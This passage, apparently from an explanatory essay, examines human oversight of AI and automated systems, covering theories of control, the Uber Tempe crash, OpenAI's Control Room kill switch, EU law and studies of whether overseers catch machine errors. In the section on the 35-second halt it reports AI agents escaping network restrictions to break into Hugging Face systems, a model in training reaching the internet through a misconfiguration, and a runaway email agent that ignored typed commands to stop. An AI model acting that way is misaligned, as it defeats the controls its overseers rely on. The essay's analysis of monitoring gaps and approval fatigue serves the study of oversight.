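### A person in a role or a whole system

Like the account of control as responsiveness to reasons, this view draws on Fischer and Ravizza's idea of guidance control, which Sterz and colleagues cite in defining self-control. But Sterz and colleagues apply the idea only to the overseer, so their conditions are tests of a person in a role, while tracking and tracing are tests of the whole arrangement.

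The two verdicts can differ. The agent running overnight on a file system that blocks deletions without a backup is under meaningful human control, but it has no effective overseer at three in the morning because the engineer is asleep. She may well have met all four conditions the evening before, when she set and tested the limits, and the two views agree when applied to that moment.

They disagree more about the tired engineer who approves almost everything. Suppose a colleague quietly installed the same protection on her file system. No valuable file disappears, and deletions now respond to the reasons that matter. She is still a poor overseer, and a company that looked only at results might not find out until it moved her to a project without the protection. A company deciding whether to deploy the agent should consider mainly the whole arrangement, but to decide whom to train or replace,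 it has to assess the person. It should also ask how much of her performance is within her control, since she may not have chosen to receive 300 prompts a day with only an hour to read them.

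## The view that control belongs to institutions

The engineer's employer decides how many agents she runs, how much time she has to check them, and whether a refusal counts for or against her. On the institutional view, control depends on decisions like these. An overseer can be in control only if her organisation gives her the authority, time, staff and incentives to act, and has a fallback for when she stops the system. Proponents of this view also call for independent checks and liability rules, because an organisation could otherwise save money by neglecting these conditions.

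The view that control belongs to institutions would be false as a universal rule. Summer Yue didn't need an institution's approval to stop her runaway email agent on its host computer, because she was using it for herself. The view is more plausible for people who oversee a system as part of their job, on terms that someone else sets. They can meet all four conditions for an overseer one day and fail two of them the next because a manager has doubled their workload.

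### When the overseer protects the system

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies on how people should oversee the algorithms that governments use. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some stress that officials may depart from the algorithm's advice, and some call for "meaningful" human input. Green argues that people cannot do what these policies ask, a claim that experiments can test. He also argues that the policies make flawed systems look acceptable. If a court wants to use software that rates how likely defendants are to reoffend, and critics object that the ratings are unfair, the court can reply that a judge always makes the final decision. People then argue about how well judges use the software instead of whether the court should use it.

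Green would make institutional oversight the main safeguard. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for this kind of decision at all, and produce evidence that its planned human oversight will work. It could then adopt the algorithm only after democratic review and approval. The agency would therefore have to measure how many of the algorithm's errors its overseers catch, and do so before deployment, when the algorithm is still easy to reject.

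However, evidence gathered beforehand can go out of date. The people who reviewed AI agents' code approved more of it as they gained experience, so a trial in their first month might have overstated how careful they would be later.

Johann Laux, who later drew the distinction between gates and switches with Kevin Baum, starts from the same doubts about overseers in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) and borrows a remedy from democratic theory. Democracies hold regular elections, divide power and let courts review what officials do, so that they don't have to rely on finding trustworthy rulers. Laux wants to build the same distrust into oversight. Among other things, overseers would have to give reasons for their decisions, serve for limited periods, make some decisions collectively and be open to review. For the code reviewers, this could mean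 a new test every few months and a rotation that moves people on before they stop reading the code.

Without such arrangements, the overseer may serve mainly as someone to blame. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) calls this position a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, a person with limited control over an automated system absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a relief valve stuck open. When a light on the control panel went out, the operators thought the valve had closed, but it meant only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators took much of the blame, although other people had designed the panel.

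In *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM*, Goldenfein asks why lawmakers still require human oversight when studies consistently suggest that it does not improve performance. He answers that organisations also use oversight as a management tool, to balance efficiency against legal compliance and to distribute liability. This could explain why a company would keep an overseer who catches no errors. Liability can still be useful, since an organisation that cannot pass the blame to its overseer has more reason to equip her properly.

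### The test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, whose job was to monitor the car and take over if necessary, sat in the driver's seat with a working wheel and brake. The US National Transportation Safety Board published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

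The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software switched between classifying her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and never correctly predicted her path. Uber's engineers had not designed it to allow for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. With 1.2 seconds left, the software detected that a collision was imminent, but Uber had programmed a one-second delay before any emergency response, to avoid reacting to false alarms. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking while the test system was driving.

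At about 44 miles per hour, a car covers roughly 110 metres in 5.6 seconds. A driver who takes a second and a half to react and then brakes hard needs a little under 60 metres to stop. Vasquez could therefore have noticed Herzberg well after the sensors did and still have stopped in time. The investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. But Vasquez spent about a third of the trip looking down, distracted by her phone according to the investigators, and looked up only about a second before the impact.

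On the causal view, Vasquez was in control. The Safety Board named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, but also listed contributing factors that no operator could have changed. Uber had assessed the risks inadequately and lacked a sufficient way to deal with operators who grew complacent. Some months before the crash, it had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Its managers could watch recordings of operators at work but rarely did. Arizona's transport department had done too little to oversee the testing.

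Only one of these parties faced criminal charges. In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

This case looks like a moral crumple zone, although Elish's term is for people with limited control, and Vasquez had a working brake and enough time to use it. Her conviction may have been fair, but it seems unfair that she was the only one convicted, since Uber's managers could also have reduced the risk and had months to do it. Punishing her did little for safety by itself, because anyone who took her seat would have faced the same long, dull shifts alone. After the crash, Uber put a second operator back in its test cars and left the Volvo's emergency braking switched on.

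### Control as setting and achieving goals

The claim that Uber itself lacked control of its test programme requires an account of what it means for an organisation to be in control. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. The goals must not be a foregone conclusion, so nobody controls the sunrise by wanting it to happen. Nobody controls whether they win a lottery either, unless they cheat, because they cannot win reliably.

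The definition separates the entity that sets a goal from the system it uses to achieve it. A delivery company is an entity, and its system includes lorries, schedules, bonuses and drivers. The drivers are also entities, with goals of their own. Control in this sense is always relative to a goal. Chin and colleagues define a function *f*(*g*, *s*) that is "yes" if system *s* can reliably achieve a plausible goal *g* and "no" otherwise. An entity is in control of *g* if *f*(*g*, *s*) is "yes" for at least one system available to it. Uber may well have been in control of the goal of collecting test miles, but not of the goal of collecting them safely.

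One of the four things an entity needs to be in control is the ability to set goals and reset them when circumstances change. Users of Carey and Everitt's manipulative chatbot cannot redirect it, even while it benefits them. A company can also lose this ability gradually. If it keeps adopting AI-written strategies without checking them against its values, its official goals may drift away from those values even though no single decision is clearly wrong.

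The system must also have a working control loop, in which it senses what is happening, decides what to do, intervenes, and then starts again by sensing the effects. An organisation has many such loops. Uber's car had one, which detected Herzberg but failed to work out what she was doing. The managers had another, which used cameras to catch inattentive operators, but nobody regularly watched the recordings, so the loop seldom got as far as a decision.

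The third requirement comes from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, who called it requisite variety. A system must have enough different responses, and they must be strong and fast enough, to match the disturbances it meets. A heater that copes with a mild winter will fail in a blizzard, and so will a powerful one whose thermostat takes a reading once a year. If a company's coding agents can delete data, leak passwords or break a customer's website, a plan for restoring backups deals only with the deleted data.

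Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system can do from what it will actually do. Only what it will actually do, its effective variety, counts towards control. The Volvo's own emergency braking could not act while Uber's system was driving, so it did not count. An employee's authority to halt a product launch may likewise not count if they would lose a bonus by using it.

The payments company Klarna learned how easily an organisation can overlook a loss of variety. It reported that an AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents and resolving routine queries in under two minutes, compared with eleven for its staff. The company sharply slowed its hiring, and service then deteriorated, especially in unusual cases. Klarna's chief executive conceded that the cuts had gone too far and promised to rehire. The company needed people for the rare cases, but managers can tell very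 little about those from an average resolution time.

Finally, the goals of the parts must be sufficiently aligned with those of the whole and with one another. They need to agree only where pursuing one goal affects another. A delivery company doesn't need to care whether a driver is learning the guitar, but it should care if a bonus for punctuality makes the driver speed. Alignment can also conflict with variety. A company that makes its engineers follow a strict checklist may get more consistent reviews, but it loses the problems an engineer would have found by following a hunch.

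This definition treats control as getting what one wants, so a company that reliably defrauds its customers is in control, and the customers may not be. Chin and colleagues accept that one group can be in control while another has lost it. When a company says that its AI is under human control, it therefore makes sense to ask which humans have control, and over which goal.

### Three layers of oversight

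An organisation can divide oversight among people who see different things. *Keeping an Eye on AI* distinguishes at least three layers of oversight. In the real-time layer, someone corrects individual outputs before they do harm, as when a radiologist changes an AI-generated report on one patient. In the systemic layer, developers look for patterns across many cases and may retrain or redesign the system. In the compliance layer, someone enforces legal and contractual duties. For instance, a hospital's compliance officer might use patients' reports to insist on retraining.

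The Safety Board's findings on Tempe fit these layers closely. Vasquez failed in real time, Uber's managers failed to look for patterns across operators, and Arizona failed to enforce adequate standards. The layers also depend on one another. A developer who studies monthly averages cannot save today's patient, so that task falls to the radiologist. But a radiologist who spots the same error for the third time cannot retrain the software. The radiologist needs a way to pass a warning on, and the developer needs a reason to act on it. If the hospital rewards staff for accepting AI reports quickly, the radiologist may never write the warning.

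### A halt within 35 seconds

OpenAI built an unusually good switch in 2026, and how it operates shows how much the rules around a switch matter. In July, AI agents in one of the company's cybersecurity evaluations got around restrictions on internet access and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. In September, a model in training exploited a network misconfiguration to reach the live internet. OpenAI paused its frontier training that month, and Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that the company restarted it on 1 October without internet access.

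OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the system that provides the causal power. The system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that each research job gets an identification number. Whenever the job needs output from a model, the software that runs the model checks with Control Room that this number is still authorised. To stop the job, someone cancels the authorisation, and the model produces nothing more for it. This can take up to 35 seconds because the software stores Control Room's recent answers to cope with the number of requests. If Control Room breaks down, it refuses all requests.

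This design does not rely on the agent's cooperation, so it avoids the fault that made Yue's typed commands fail. It also does not rely on the research program, which may keep running but can get no more output from the model.

However, the 35 seconds begin only when someone or something decides to stop the job, as CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out. Most of the delay is likely to come earlier. Under the rules that OpenAI described in August, it aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. For likely violations of critical security boundaries, the responsible teams then have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false. If they cannot, the company expects them to pause the activity. If each stage takes the full time, the total is

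30 minutes + 30 minutes + 35 seconds = 60 minutes 35 seconds,

of which the switch accounts for about 1%. Reducing its delay to zero, as OpenAI hopes to do, would hardly change the total.

Whether an hour is fast enough depends on how quickly an agent can do damage. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that when OpenAI replayed the July incident with its new monitoring, the alert came about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. In the September incident, the alert came within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. An agent that could do its damage in ten minutes would have finished before that review began.

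The rule about pausing is an institutional achievement because it determines what happens when people are unsure. Anyone who wants to continue an expensive run has to show that nothing is wrong, whereas without the rule, a researcher who wanted to stop it might have to prove to her colleagues that something was. This is close to what vigilance requires in the shutdown model, and it does not depend on the researcher being unusually brave.

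Other institutional controls apply before a model runs. Every research job in which a model acts as an agent must have an approved safety case, an evidence-backed argument that the job is safe enough to go ahead. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model must also pass a safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and another before public release. An internal advisory group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. In Baum and Laux's terms, these reviews are gates, whereas Control Room is a switch.

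There is some evidence that institutions can hold models back. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model needed more time to meet the company's safety standards, and OpenAI has accepted significant costs and delays to its research. Monitoring alone adds an estimated 20% to the computing power used by the models being monitored. Pausing training is also less disruptive than losing a system people already depend on, since customers can keep using the existing models.

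OpenAI sets the standard, gathers the evidence and decides whether the evidence is good enough, with no independent check. CIOL notes that the company has not published independent tests of Control Room, or figures on how often it has stopped a job and how often the alarm was false. Outsiders can therefore see that OpenAI sometimes stops, but they cannot tell whether it stops when it should.

### What European law requires

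Two European laws deal with the human role in automated decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, protects people subject to a decision, while Article 14 of the AI Act is about the people who oversee the system.

| | GDPR, Article 22 | AI Act, Article 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Covers | Decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone | AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring and credit |
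| Basic rule | People have a right not to be subject to such decisions, unless a contract makes them necessary, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents | Providers must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use |
| Role of the human | Where the decision rests on a contract or consent, the person affected can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the result | Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output and stop it |
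| Applies from | 25 May 2018 | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system |

The word "solely" seems to make Article 22 easy to avoid, since a company could ask an employee to sign every decision. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculated the probability that people would repay their debts and sold the scores to lenders. A woman whose loan application had failed asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA argued that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The court reasoned that people would otherwise lack protection, because the agency would not count as making a decision and the lender would not know how the score had been calculated.

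The test under the ruling is how much the human contributes to the result, and a signature alone does not show that. This fits Green's criticism well, because an organisation can no longer escape the rule just by placing a person at the end of the process. But the ruling does not specify how much independent judgement a loan officer must exercise before the lender no longer counts as drawing strongly on the score. Even where Article 22 applies, it gives a right to human intervention without ensuring that the human has enough time or information to intervene usefully.

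Article 14 has more on what an overseer must be able to do, and Article 26 adds that the organisation using a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These institutional conditions are minimal. *Better together* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) criticises the Act for lacking provisions on organisational oversight and on how long oversight should last. It also points out that the Act does not regulate liability directly, although its division of duties between providers and users will affect who has to answer for a mistake. A company could train its overseer and give her authority but still send her 300 cases an hour, and a court would then have to decide whether she had the necessary support.

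The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but most of its duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to apply from August 2026, until the EU gave final approval to a delay in June 2026. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have to meet EU safety rules. Until those duties apply, Article 22 is the only one of the two provisions that someone can rely on in court.

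Even after those dates, many AI agents may fall outside Article 14. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk, because high-risk status depends largely on intended use. An agent that screens job applicants would probably be covered, but the engineer's coding agent probably would not, even if it could delete every applicant's records.

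### Whether anyone is left in charge

Spreading control across an organisation can make it harder to find anyone who has it. Suppose the coding agent deletes the customer records. One company trained the model, another built the agent and a third employs the engineer. Each can truthfully say that the others could have prevented the loss. Gardhouse and colleagues call this the problem of many hands, and argue that agents make it worse by widening the gaps between what the companies know. The model's developer may not know what tools the agent has, and the employer may not know how the agent's developer tested it.

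The problem also arises within a single team. *Keeping an Eye on AI* tested a template for documenting oversight by applying it to a hiring system. This showed that two people were formally responsible for overseeing the system, and that each might leave the work to the other. The same thing could happen with two operators in a test car. If each looks away a third of the time, independently of the other, both are looking away only one ninth of the time. But if each relaxes because the other is there, and looks away 60% of the time, both are looking away 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6), which is slightly worse than having one operator who looks away a third of the time.

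This is a serious objection to organisations that share out control carelessly, but going back to a single overseer would not answer it. Vasquez was alone in the car, and the managers' decisions still affected what happened. A better reply is to assign each decision to a named person. One can be responsible for the limits on what the agent may delete, another for checking that backups work, and a third for stopping the agent when an alarm sounds. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition then applies to each decision separately, so the person who answers for the backups must understand how they can fail.

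An organisation can also decide in advance what happens if nobody acts. Under OpenAI's rule, an activity pauses unless someone shows that the alert is false, so the outcome should be safe even if the team is confused. Such defaults cannot settle every dispute between companies, and liability law matters more in the disputes that remain. If the law makes the agent's developer liable for losses that the employer could not have foreseen, the developer has a reason to tell the employer more.

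### Approval that nobody reads

A procedure can have every role filled and still fail. In May 2026 Starbucks Korea promoted a tumbler it called a "tank" with a "Tank Day" on 18 May, the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre, in which soldiers killed pro-democracy protesters. Many people took the slogan, "Thwack it on the table", as mockery of the democracy movement. A boycott followed, and the chief executive lost his job. According to Chin and colleagues, an employee had allegedly asked an AI tool for a phrase to rhyme with an existing slogan. Seven people reportedly took part in a four-stage approval process, but some signed without opening the attachments, and none raised any historical concern.

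Counting approvals would have been a very misleading way to measure control here, because approvals in a chain are rarely independent. The fifth person to sign may reasonably assume that the first four have read the document, and the first may assume that later reviewers will catch anything important. If each of the seven had independently had even a 50% chance of noticing the problem, the chance of all seven missing it would have been less than 1% (0.5⁷ ≈ 0.008).

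The offending slogan was also reportedly added after the approvals and never sent back to the reviewers, so more careful reading would not have caught it. Software could quite easily prevent this by making an approval valid only for the exact text the reviewer saw. Reviewers would still have to read the text and know what 18 May means to people in Gwangju.

A defender of the institutional view can accept all this, since an institution is more than its written procedures. On Chin and colleagues' account, seven signatures given without reading are a control loop without sensing, so Starbucks Korea did not have the control that its paperwork suggested. But the defender also concedes something to the views that focus on the overseer, because somebody still has to notice what is wrong, even when a good institution gives people time to read, a reason to do it and the authority to object. An organisation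 can test whether anybody does by occasionally giving its reviewers a known error and counting how many of them stop it.

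## Do people in the loop catch the machine's errors?

Computer scientists, economists and AI companies have measured what people do when they can overrule a machine. If people usually corrected the machine's errors, the driver model would be good enough in practice, whatever the correct theory of control is.

### Correcting wrong answers and spoiling right ones

Someone who can overrule a machine may correct its wrong answers, but may also replace its right ones. Suppose the machine is right in a share *a* of cases, and the person corrects a share *c* of its errors and spoils a share *s* of its right answers. Together they are right in this share of cases:

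*a*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

A person reviewing a machine's answers helps only if they correct more errors than they introduce. If *a* is the share of answers the machine gets right, *c* the share of its errors the person corrects, and *s* the share of its right answers the person spoils, then (1 − *a*)*c* must exceed *as*. If the machine is right 73% of the time, someone who spoils one right answer in ten must correct more than 27% of the errors to help. If it is right 99% of the time, the same person does more harm than good even if they correct every error. Overseers therefore have to be more selective about when they override machines as the machines improve.

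This calculation treats all errors as equally bad, and often they aren't. The engineer with the coding agent can accept some needless refusals, because each takes a few minutes, while a missed error could mean losing the customer records. But even in the earlier invented example, where bad actions were very harmful, an overseer had to catch about 57% of them to break even.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* distinguishes three standards of effective oversight, each more demanding than the last. Handover means that a person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. Error detection means that the person spots bad outputs and decides whether to override them. Synergy means that the person and the system together do better than either alone. The driver model needs error detection, but most experiments measure synergy, or only whether a machine's advice helps people. An overseer can be worth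 having even without synergy. For example, a pharmacist who stops one fatal dose but needlessly changes three harmless ones saves a life, even though the machine would have been more accurate alone.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself, leads to two kinds of error. A radiologist makes an error of omission if she overlooks a tumour because the software marked nothing. She makes an error of commission if she recalls a healthy patient because the software marked a shadow she would otherwise have dismissed. People also make the opposite mistake, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. They forgive a machine's errors less readily than a person's, and so ignore advice that would have helped them.

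### Forecasts about defendants and borrowers

Before he criticised oversight policies, Ben Green ran experiments on oversight with the computer scientist Yiling Chen. In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), they asked 554 online workers to estimate how likely 25 real defendants were to be rearrested or miss their trial if released. A randomly chosen group also saw a risk score from a statistical model. The courts had released all these defendants, so the researchers knew what had happened. They scored each forecast as 1 − (prediction − outcome)², so a forecast of 50% always earned 0.75 points.

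In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen repeated the test in March 2019 with 1,156 people judging defendants and 732 judging loan applicants. This time they also tried different ways of presenting the score. In the most successful version, people made their own forecast before seeing the score and could then revise it.

| Average points per forecast | People alone | People shown the score | People who judged first, then saw the score | Score alone |
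|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants, June 2018 | 0.756 | 0.786 | not tested | 0.807 |
| Defendants, March 2019 | 0.750 | 0.774 | 0.782 | 0.803 |
| Loan applicants, March 2019 | 0.757 | 0.802 | 0.813 | 0.823 |

In every row, people did better with the score than without it, but they would have done better still by copying it. In the first experiment, people who saw the score also wrongly rated 14.8% of the defendants who went on to comply as likely to break the terms of release. The rate was 17.7% for people without the score and 10.1% for the score alone.

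People who judged first gained most of the benefit before they saw the score for the current case. Their initial forecasts about defendants averaged 0.772, against 0.750 for people who never saw a score. Green and Chen suggest that seeing the score on earlier cases had trained them. When people were told the true outcome after each case, many began to forecast 0% or 100%, and their accuracy fell to about that of people with no score.

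The worst finding for oversight is that people didn't reliably follow the score more closely when it was accurate, as an effective overseer would. The second experiment tested this in ten combinations of task and presentation. People followed the score more closely when it was accurate in one, did the reverse in three, and showed no clear pattern in the other six. They also couldn't tell how accurate the score was. In the first experiment, the more confident people were, the worse they tended to do, and their opinion of the score's fairness was unrelated to the actual gap in its errors between black and white defendants.

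People also added unfairness of their own by raising their forecast above the score more often for black defendants (30%) than for white ones (22%). They seem to have done this mainly by giving extra weight to facts such as prior arrests, which the score had already counted and which were more common among the black defendants. Having people make a forecast before they saw the score reduced one measure of this disparity by more than 80%.

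Because participants were randomly assigned to see the score or not, these experiments are good evidence about its effect on average accuracy, but weaker evidence about whether people catch its errors. A forecast of 20% is not a mistake just because the defendant is later rearrested, so there was often no visible error to catch. The participants also had almost no information that the model lacked, since they saw its five inputs plus the defendant's race and gender. The task was also very hard. About 30% of released defendants in the wider data broke the terms of their release, and someone who answered "30%" every time would have earned about 0.79 points on that population, roughly as many as people who studied each case and saw the score.

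### Combining hundreds of experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95% of the systems, a person in the loop made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. The researchers measured differences with Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two averages divided by how much individual results vary. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

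The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination outperformed both when people were better (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

Two tasks in the analysis can be compared directly, because the same researchers used the same design for both and the AI was right 73% of the time in each. On fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. On photographs of birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine.

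Putting these percentages into the formula for *c* and *s* also tells us something about error correction. Oversight succeeded in the bird task, where people raised accuracy from 73% to 90%. They must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors in every hundred photographs, or 63%, and more if they spoiled any right answers. The hotel result is harder to interpret, because people may have corrected no errors and spoiled about 5% of the right answers, or corrected half the errors and spoiled 24%. A drop in accuracy shows only that people spoiled more right answers than they corrected errors.

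Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, which produces text and images. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). In the 171 results that also tested the AI alone, the combination again did worse than the better of the two (*g* = −0.35, with an interval from −0.52 to −0.18). This interval overlaps the earlier one, so the difference is not good evidence that the problem has got worse.

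Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of the task. In 2024 only three experiments had assigned the parts in advance, and their slightly positive average could easily have been due to chance. By 2026 the association was statistically significant, but Vaccaro and colleagues call it exploratory because experiments that divide the work may differ in other ways. AI agents searched for papers, read them and extracted the data for the newer analysis, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The analysis leaves out work that has not been peer reviewed, so it probably underrepresents the newest models.

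Pooled averages have a more basic limit as evidence about oversight. They measure how well people did overall rather than how many errors they stopped, and they combine results in each experiment's own units, so they don't reflect how serious the errors were. An AI that made one disastrous error in ten thousand cases would score very well in most of these experiments, as would an overseer who never caught that error.

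### Judges in Virginia

Judges know far more about a defendant than an online worker does, and they decide real cases. In July 2002 Virginia began giving its judges a risk score for many people convicted of drug offences, theft and fraud. The score came from a simple checklist that added up points for facts such as age, employment and prior convictions. If a defendant scored low enough, a ticked box on the cover sheet recommended an alternative to the usual jail or prison sentence, but the judge made the final decision.

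Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges changed their sentencing in response to risk scores, but with no detectable gain in public safety and no fall in incarceration. In the working-paper version, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) measured the effect of the form's recommendation for an alternative to incarceration by comparing defendants who scored just below the cutoff with otherwise very similar defendants just above it. Those who just qualified for the recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Still, fewer than half of the people recommended for an alternative received one.

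We would not expect this from automation bias. Other American judges have ignored such tools even more. After Kentucky required judges to consider a risk score in 2011, the tool recommended immediate release without bail money for 90% of defendants. Green and Chen report that the share actually released this way rose only to 35% and then gradually fell back.

When the Virginia judges departed from the score, the clearest pattern was leniency towards the young. Young people reoffend more often, so the checklist gave them more points, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that the scores raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants, and that the increase would have been about 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation. The judges were pursuing an aim that the score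 left out, rather than missing the machine's errors. On the responsiveness view, pursuing such aims is much of what a human is there to do.

In the courts where the score influenced judges most, the sentencing gap between black and white defendants widened, partly because judges used their discretion to sentence black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Judges also told the researchers that they had more to fear from releasing someone who reoffended than from jailing someone who would not have reoffended. This gives a judge a reason to reject a low score even when it is right.

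Nobody could have spotted these patterns in a single case. Judges had to justify in writing any sentence outside the guidelines, but the low-risk recommendation only widened the range of permitted sentences, so a judge could disregard it without giving a reason. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, argues that this left no way to audit the reasons for individual decisions, and that the racial pattern became visible only when economists analysed the sentences in bulk.

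The Virginia study shows what happened to sentencing and crime when real judges received a real score. It can't be used to calculate how often judges caught the score's errors, because their decisions and the score partly addressed different questions. Stevenson and Doleac found that even a well-built score could explain less than 3% of the variation in who reoffended, which leaves much room for honest disagreement.

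### A cancer trial and a software company

The best evidence for combining people with AI comes from breast cancer screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026) reports the full results of a randomised trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other, AI software scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. Two radiologists then read each mammogram with the highest scores, and one read each of the rest.

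Radiologists with AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% without it. They therefore missed about a quarter fewer cancers, and they raised no more false alarms. Interim results had shown that AI cut their reading workload by 44%. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but this difference could be due to chance. That uncertainty matters because a programme can also raise its detection rate by finding slow-growing cancers that would never have caused harm.

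This trial is much stronger than the laboratory experiments in some respects, because experts did their own jobs on real patients over a long period. It shows that radiologists with AI do better than radiologists without it. But it compared two whole ways of working and had no group in which the software decided alone, so we can't tell how often the radiologists caught the software's mistakes, or whether the software would have done as well without them. The rate of false alarms could have stayed steady because radiologists rejected many wrong marks or because the software made few of them.

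The way the work was arranged may explain part of the success. Radiologists still read every mammogram and used the software as a guide to where to spend their time, rather than being asked to approve its verdict on each image.

Evidence from software is also encouraging. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the company later reversed did not rise. One would expect that share to rise if reviewers had begun approving bad code.

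However, the reversal rate is only an indirect measure of what reviewers catch. It can stay flat because reviewers stop the bad changes, because the AI writes few of them, or because nobody has noticed the damage yet. Even if the rate stays at, say, 2%, a team that goes from 100 changes a month to 200 will reverse four a month instead of two. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the reversed changes broke.

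### What approval rates reveal about AI agents

Someone who reviews an agent's commands has a simpler task than a judge or a radiologist, since each prompt needs only a yes or no. Companies can count these answers. Users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts, according to the company's figures. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* gives an earlier figure of 93%.

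Approval rates like these are almost useless for judging how many dangerous commands people catch, as the example of the careful engineer and the tired one showed. If one command in 200 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.5% and someone who refuses nothing approves 100%. Real users approve 97%, so they refuse six times as many commands as the perfect reviewer would. The rise from 93% to 97% is just as hard to interpret. Users may have grown careless, but the agent may also have proposed fewer commands worth refusing, or the most demanding users may have switched to another way of working.

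A quick answer doesn't prove inattention either. Lumbroso points out that a one-word approval can follow real deliberation if the agent's reasons are on record and the approver has read them. To distinguish such approvals from rubber stamps, Lumbroso proposes recording with each consequential decision a condition that would have reversed it. The engineer could note that she approved a deletion because last night's backup included the folder. Anyone could then check the backup and see that, without it, she should have refused. She could do this for the few commands that can't be undone, though hardly 300 times a day.

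The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that in Anthropic's data from early 2026, new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that this share passed 40% after roughly 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns to 9%. gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026) interprets this as a change of strategy, with people watching for trouble instead of checking every step. The Decoder's article, however, says that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

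Both readings fit the numbers. Someone who approves each command can stop the agent by refusing, so people who give up approvals would have to interrupt more to exercise the same control. Part of the shift may be unrelated to vigilance. According to Anthropic's own account, reposted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), manual approval was the default, so some experienced users may have changed the settings to suit themselves. The data also don't show whether people interrupted at the right moments.

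A test with known dangers avoids these problems, and Anthropic ran one in 2026. Hyrax reports that human testers blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while the company's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers blocked about 17% early on but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated check did not get worse over a session.

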